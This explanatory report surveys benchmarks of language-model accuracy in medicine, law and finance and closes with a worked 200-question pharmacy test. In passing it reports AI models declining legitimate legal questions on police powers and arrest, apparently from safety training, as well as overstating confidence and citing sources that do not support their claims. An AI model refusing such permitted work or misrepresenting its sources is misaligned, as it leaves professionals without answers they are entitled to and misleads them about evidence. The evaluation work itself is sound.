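A doctor judging a single answer needs evidence other than a benchmark average. The doctor could ask the model how likely it is to be right, but models tend to overstate their confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) therefore tested, in *Beyond Confidence*, whether asking the model other questions works better.

Researchers gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, science and hard factual questions from AA-Omniscience. After each response, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, such as the effort the task took and its ability to do the task. The researchers treated these ratings as signals, without assuming that they reflect real self-knowledge.

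The researchers compared the signals using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. The best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on task difficulty and model type. Picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but the effort and ability scales were repeatedly the best across models, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

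Effort was the most informative signal for tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence were most informative for tasks that mainly need recall. The eight subject areas matched particular signals less closely. For a tax lawyer, whether a tax question requires a calculation or a remembered rule may therefore matter more than its subject.

Combining the ratings worked better still, but only when the method learned each rating's weight from graded answers. On hard tasks, the best such method raised AUROC by 11 points for proprietary models and 17 for open-weight ones, compared with confidence alone. A simple average of all the ratings did worse than confidence alone. A hospital using a learned method would need graded medical answers to train it on, or would have to assume that weights learned elsewhere also work in medicine.

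A warning signal also doesn't remove the need to know the error rate in the field. Suppose a signal flags 70% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 20% of right ones. For 1,000 answers in each of two fields, the results would be:

| | Field with 10% errors | Field with 50% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without a warning | 720 | 400 |
| Wrong answers without a warning | 30 | 150 |
| Share of answers without a warning that are wrong | 4% | 27% |

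The warning signal works equally well in both fields, but an answer without a warning is almost seven times as likely to be wrong in the second. A doctor who sees no warning needs an estimate of how often the model is wrong on similar medical questions to tell which of these risks applies.

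## Factual accuracy measured in medicine, law and finance

Tests within medicine, law and finance give very different estimates of how often the same model is wrong. In one test, GPT-5 corrected 88.5% of the false assumptions in a set of health questions. In another, a judge model found support for only 16% of the medical claims that GPT-5 made with citations. GPT-5's FACTS Score is 61.8%, which is far from both figures.

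### Medical exams without the answer choices

Language models now do very well on multiple-choice medical exams. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four public sets. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7%, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. Their scores are far above the roughly 70% one might expect from the FACTS results, though these models are also newer. On questions from Indian entrance exams, the same two models scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%.

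The researchers then gave 12 of the models the same questions without the answer choices. They left out one set, where the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the correct choice. Average accuracy on the remaining 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | With choices (%) | Without choices (%) | Rank with choices | Rank without |
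|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 1 | 1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 6 | 5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 10 | 7 |

The models' ranking changed mainly in the middle. The top four kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two formats across all 12 models is 0.91. A multiple-choice score is therefore a good guide to which model knows more medicine, but it overestimates by about 31 points how often a model can produce the answer without being shown options.

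When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, the two MedGemma models, which Google adapted to medicine, lost more points than any others. MedGemma 27B went from slightly ahead of Mistral Large 3, a general model, to almost nine points behind it. Mistral Large 3 has 25 times as many parameters, so this doesn't show that medical training does harm. Many hospitals have to keep patient data on their own computers, which often limits them to small models, and multiple-choice tests make small models look better than they are. Without the choices, the average lead of a developer's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

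Guessing explains part of the overall drop. If a model knows 50.9% of the answers and picks one of four choices at random for the rest, it scores:

0.509 + 0.25 × 0.491 = 63%

That accounts for 12 of the 31 points. Models can also rule out unlikely choices, or recognise an answer they wouldn't have produced, as Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions about Wikipedia facts.

Some questions also have more than one correct answer without the choices. One asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The expected answer is CRISPR, but a model that can't see the choices could name TALENs, which are also gene-editing tools, and might be marked wrong. This problem is probably most common in the Indian questions, which ask for single facts. Accuracy fell by 36 points on those, compared with 29 on the American licensing questions, which describe a patient.

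The judge's strictness is unlikely to explain most of the drop. An outside expert, a veterinarian with training in pharmacology and clinical reasoning, reviewed 25 answers that the judge had rejected and agreed with every rejection. If more than about 11% of the judge's rejections had been mistakes, the sample would very probably have included one. Mistakes at that rate would have lowered average accuracy by only about 5 points.

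Medical answer keys contain errors too. On 107 of the 3,076 questions, all 12 models disagreed with the key, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 keyed answers and judged that 65 were wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no more defensible than another choice. No clinician has confirmed these judgments. Removing these questions and 60 other doubtful ones raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

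Memorised exam questions seem to matter less. When the models were given only the answer choices, the best of them reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions, which might mean the exams were in their training data. But average multiple-choice accuracy on questions a model could not reconstruct was 81.0%, only 1.3 points below the overall figure.

### Cases and conversations

HealthBench Professional resembles the way clinicians use a chatbot more closely than an exam does. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a study that uses it alongside other medical benchmarks. In each case, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician, and the reply is graded against criteria that physicians wrote for that case. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are adjusted for length because longer replies can influence automated grading.

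A rubric score measures how many of a set of criteria a reply meets, weighted by points, which is different from accuracy. Suppose a rubric gives five points for the right drug, three for a warning about kidney function and two for a follow-up date. A reply that only names the right drug scores 50 out of 100, although everything in it is true. Another reply could score 100 and still contain a false sentence that no criterion covers. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the replies contain an error, and it can't be compared with a FACTS Score of 60.

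A model that uses tools can also fail without stating anything false. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also uses, has models carry out tasks in electronic health records across 100 cases from 21 specialties. Software checks the state of the record, and a rubric covers the reasoning and documentation. A model that identifies the right dose but enters it in the wrong field would fail the software check.

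### Claims that need a source

Doctors and lawyers usually need to know where a claim comes from. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can support their claims with real sources over several turns of a conversation. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model has to work out whether a witness may testify that the mechanic had talked, the night before, of visiting his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the British body that issues treatment guidance.

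For the legal, medical and research questions, the test works as follows:

1. The model answers an opening question and has to cite a source for each factual claim.
2. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.
3. Software picks up to five claims from each of the three answers. With 100 opening questions per field, that makes up to 1,500 claims.
4. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited source and reads it, including PDF files.
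5. The claim fails if the source doesn't exist, if the reference is wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so there the judge checks the whole response and fails it if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues call the share of failures the hallucination rate, but it is a different measure from the one Artificial Analysis uses. The table gives the percentage of unsupported claims, or of failed responses for coding:

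| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research papers | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |

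These rates are much worse than the FACTS results suggest, but an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, so Gemini 3 Pro's 85.9% doesn't mean that 86% of its medical statements were untrue. A model fails if it gives the recommended treatment correctly but cites the wrong guideline. Without web search, a model has to recall both the fact and the document that contains it.

The models' recall of trivia did not predict their results in law and medicine. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, but on HalluHard the three were within about two points of each other in both fields. Claude's low Parametric score partly reflects how often it declined to answer, and the models' settings may have differed between the tests. Even so, a law firm that chose Gemini 3 Pro for its 46-point lead over Claude on Parametric would have gained nothing on HalluHard's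 legal questions.

Web search helped a great deal with medical guidelines, especially for Claude, whose share of unsupported claims fell from 85.6% to 29.2%. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Search nearly solves trivia questions, but guideline questions are harder because the model has to both find the right document and describe its contents correctly.

The results for research papers show these two steps separately. With search, only 7.0% of Claude 4.5 Opus's claims had a missing or incorrect reference, down from 38.6% without it, but in 29.5% of its claims the source didn't support the content. For GPT-5.2 with search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The remaining errors are slow for users to catch, because they have to read a paper to find out that it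 has been misdescribed, whereas they can check that it exists in a minute.

Claude 4.5 Opus passed 62.1% of the time on FACTS Grounding, which supplies the document and fails a response for a single unsupported claim. On HalluHard, 70.8% of Claude's medical claims were supported when it had web search. Among answers with five claims, the share with all five supported would be about 18% (0.708⁵) if the unsupported claims were spread independently, and 71% if they were all concentrated in the same answers. The true figure must lie between the two, so Claude may be considerably less reliable when it has to find the document itself.

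Mistakes also build up during a conversation. In the fields that require citations, the share of unsupported claims rose in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in a later one. A test made up of single questions, such as Parametric, can't detect this. In coding, the share fell in later answers, probably because users' requests became narrower as the conversation continued.

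On legal cases, the share of GPT-5.2's claims that were unsupported fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning effort, while Claude 4.5 Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Differences of a few points are uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked it on about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. Its decisions about content matched theirs 87.9% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

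### Legal research tools and invented citations

Several companies sell legal research tools that are meant to prevent such errors. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database of cases and statutes and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Some providers advertised their citations as "hallucination-free". *AI on Trial* (2024), published by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported that leading products hallucinated on at least one query in six when Stanford researchers tested them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

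The chatbots failed far more often than the leading models do on FACTS, and the best tools failed less often. But both studies tested systems that are now more than two years old. The two rates also come from separate studies, so the gap between them isn't a precise measure of how much a legal database helps.

HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford work. About a third of the claims made by the best models of late 2025 were still unsupported, even with web search. This doesn't show that legal AI got worse after 2024, because HalluHard counts claims rather than queries, has models search the open web instead of a legal database, and challenges their answers with two follow-up questions.

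The best-known legal errors are those that reach a court. A New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and Stanford HAI notes that many similar incidents followed. Chief Justice John Roberts warned lawyers about the problem in his annual report for 2023.

A count of such court cases shows that lawyers keep making this mistake, but not how often models invent citations. An error rate needs a denominator, which here would be the number of filings that lawyers wrote with AI, and nobody knows that number. The count also depends on how carefully lawyers check their drafts and how often a judge or an opponent notices a false citation. In this invented example, the count quadruples while the error rate halves:

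| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those that someone notices | 50% | 80% |
| Court cases counted | 100 | 400 |

Such a count would also leave out real cases that a filing misdescribes. If legal research resembles the research questions in HalluHard, models with web search now misdescribe real cases more often than they invent fake ones.

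### False assumptions in finance, health and law

People who ask for advice often have some of the facts wrong, and *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correct such errors. It has 400 questions, 200 on health and 100 each on finance and law, half of them basic and half advanced. Each presents a false statement as common knowledge, then asks a related question. For example, one finance question states that cash is the least liquid asset, then asks why advisers recommend keeping an emergency fund in cash. A response passes if a reader would realise from it that the statement is false. All six models passed on the cash question.

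The table shows the percentage of false assertions that GPT-5 corrected, with the average of the six models:

| Field | GPT-5, basic | GPT-5, advanced | Average, basic | Average, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 90 | 87 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Finance | 96 | 82 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
| Law | 94 | 92 | 70.0 | 76.0 |

Finance has the highest average on basic questions and the largest drop on advanced ones. GPT-5's overall 89% for finance understates its accuracy on questions about savings and overstates it on company valuation. With 50 questions in each group, though, the margin of error on the 82% score is about 11 points either way.

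GPT-5's average of 90.2% is 28 points above its FACTS Score. The task is easier in one respect, because the model only needs to recognise that an assertion is false. Szelestey and colleagues also used GPT-5 to draft the test's true statements and turn them into questions, which people then reviewed. Facts that GPT-5 doesn't know are therefore less likely to appear in the test, so its score is probably too high.

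In another respect the test is stricter than an accuracy test, because a model must also address false assertions in the question. One health question falsely states that the first successful organ transplant was a heart, then asks who performed the first successful heart transplant. A model that names the surgeon correctly but ignores the false statement fails, and only GPT-5 passed. All six models failed a finance question that contains a false assertion about the ratio of cash to revenue but asks about the ratio of debt to equity, so a good explanation of debt to equity would not be enough to pass.

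Missing answers changed the ranking. Qwen3-Next-80B corrected 73.3% of the assertions when empty or garbled responses counted as failures. When the researchers removed every question on which any model had failed to give a proper response, its score rose to 94.7%, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.4%. The published percentages imply that only 225 of the 400 questions were left. Many of the failures in law concerned police powers, arrest or criminal liability, which matter to criminal defence lawyers, and Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety training blocked the answers.

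Models seem to do worse on meaningless questions than on questions based on a false fact. BullshitBench has 100 meaningless questions from finance, law, medicine, physics and software. One is about how switching from tabs to spaces in code will affect customer retention. The Decoder (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 flagged the problem in only about 45% of the questions and GPT-5.5 Pro in about 35%, while Anthropic's Claude models did best. With 100 questions, the gap between the two GPT models could be due to chance, but both rates are low. An analyst who has misunderstood a financial ratio could easily ask such a question without noticing.

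### One model on several tests

GPT-5's results show how much the task matters. All figures are percentages, and the HalluHard ones are for GPT-5 with thinking and without web search:

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Score | Passing, averaged over four general tests | 61.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, all fields | A correct answer from memory | 39 |
| AdversaRiskQA, health | Correcting a false assertion | 88.5 |
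| AdversaRiskQA, finance | Correcting a false assertion | 89 |
| AdversaRiskQA, law | Correcting a false assertion | 93 |
| HalluHard, medical guidelines | A claim that its cited source supports | 16 |
| HalluHard, legal cases | A claim that its cited source supports | 53 |

Scores across AdversaRiskQA's three fields differ by less than five points, but scores on the two health tests differ by more than 70. The accuracy figure a hospital finds for GPT-5 in medicine could therefore be high or low, depending on which test it consults.

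Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science. The field made little difference to the results, but in the arts and research questions it mattered whether the subject was obscure or made up. Models often recognised that a painting or paper was made up and declined to answer, but guessed about real ones that few people have written about. The experiment didn't include medicine, law or finance. If the pattern holds there, models would be more likely to guess about a rarely used drug than about one that doesn't exist.

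### A local test of 200 questions

An organisation can measure accuracy on its own work with a few hundred questions. Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a model to answer staff questions about drugs. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from those that staff asked over the past six months. If someone picks the memorable ones instead, the test will probably be too hard.
2. Have two pharmacists write the reference answers before they see any response from a model. They should also define a serious error in advance, for example a wrong dose that could injure a patient.
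3. Run the questions through the exact product that staff will use, with the same drug reference, settings and instructions about when to decline.
4. Have the pharmacists grade the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

The results might look like this:

| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 20 | 10% |
| Wrong, not serious | 26 | 13% |
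| Wrong, serious | 4 | 2% |

The margin of error for the accuracy is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 6.0 points

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. That is precise enough to conclude that the pharmacy's staff can't use the answers unchecked. Accuracy alone leaves out the other three rows. A second model with 150 right answers, 48 abstentions and two harmless errors would also score 75% but be much safer.

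Serious errors are rare, so 200 questions are too few to measure their rate precisely. A test that small can reveal that a model is dangerous but can't establish that it is safe. With four serious errors in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Even if the pharmacists found none, it could be as high as 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by 200). To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 questions without a serious error.

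A random sample also contains few unusual questions. If a tenth of the questions concern rare drugs, about 20 of them will be in the test. The pharmacy could instead test 100 questions about common drugs and 100 about rare ones, but then it has to weight the results. With 90% right on common drugs and 50% on rare ones, the plain average is 70%. The accuracy in daily use would be:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

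To choose between two models, the pharmacy should give both the same 200 questions. Suppose the first model correctly answers 24 questions that the second gets wrong, and the second correctly answers 12 that the first gets wrong. The first then leads by 6 percentage points, barely more than the margin of error of about 5.8. If each model were given a separate set of 200 questions, the first would need a lead of about 8.5 points to exceed the margin of error.

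The pharmacy should keep the questions private and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The model can change even if the name in the contract or software stays the same, as happened when Google redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
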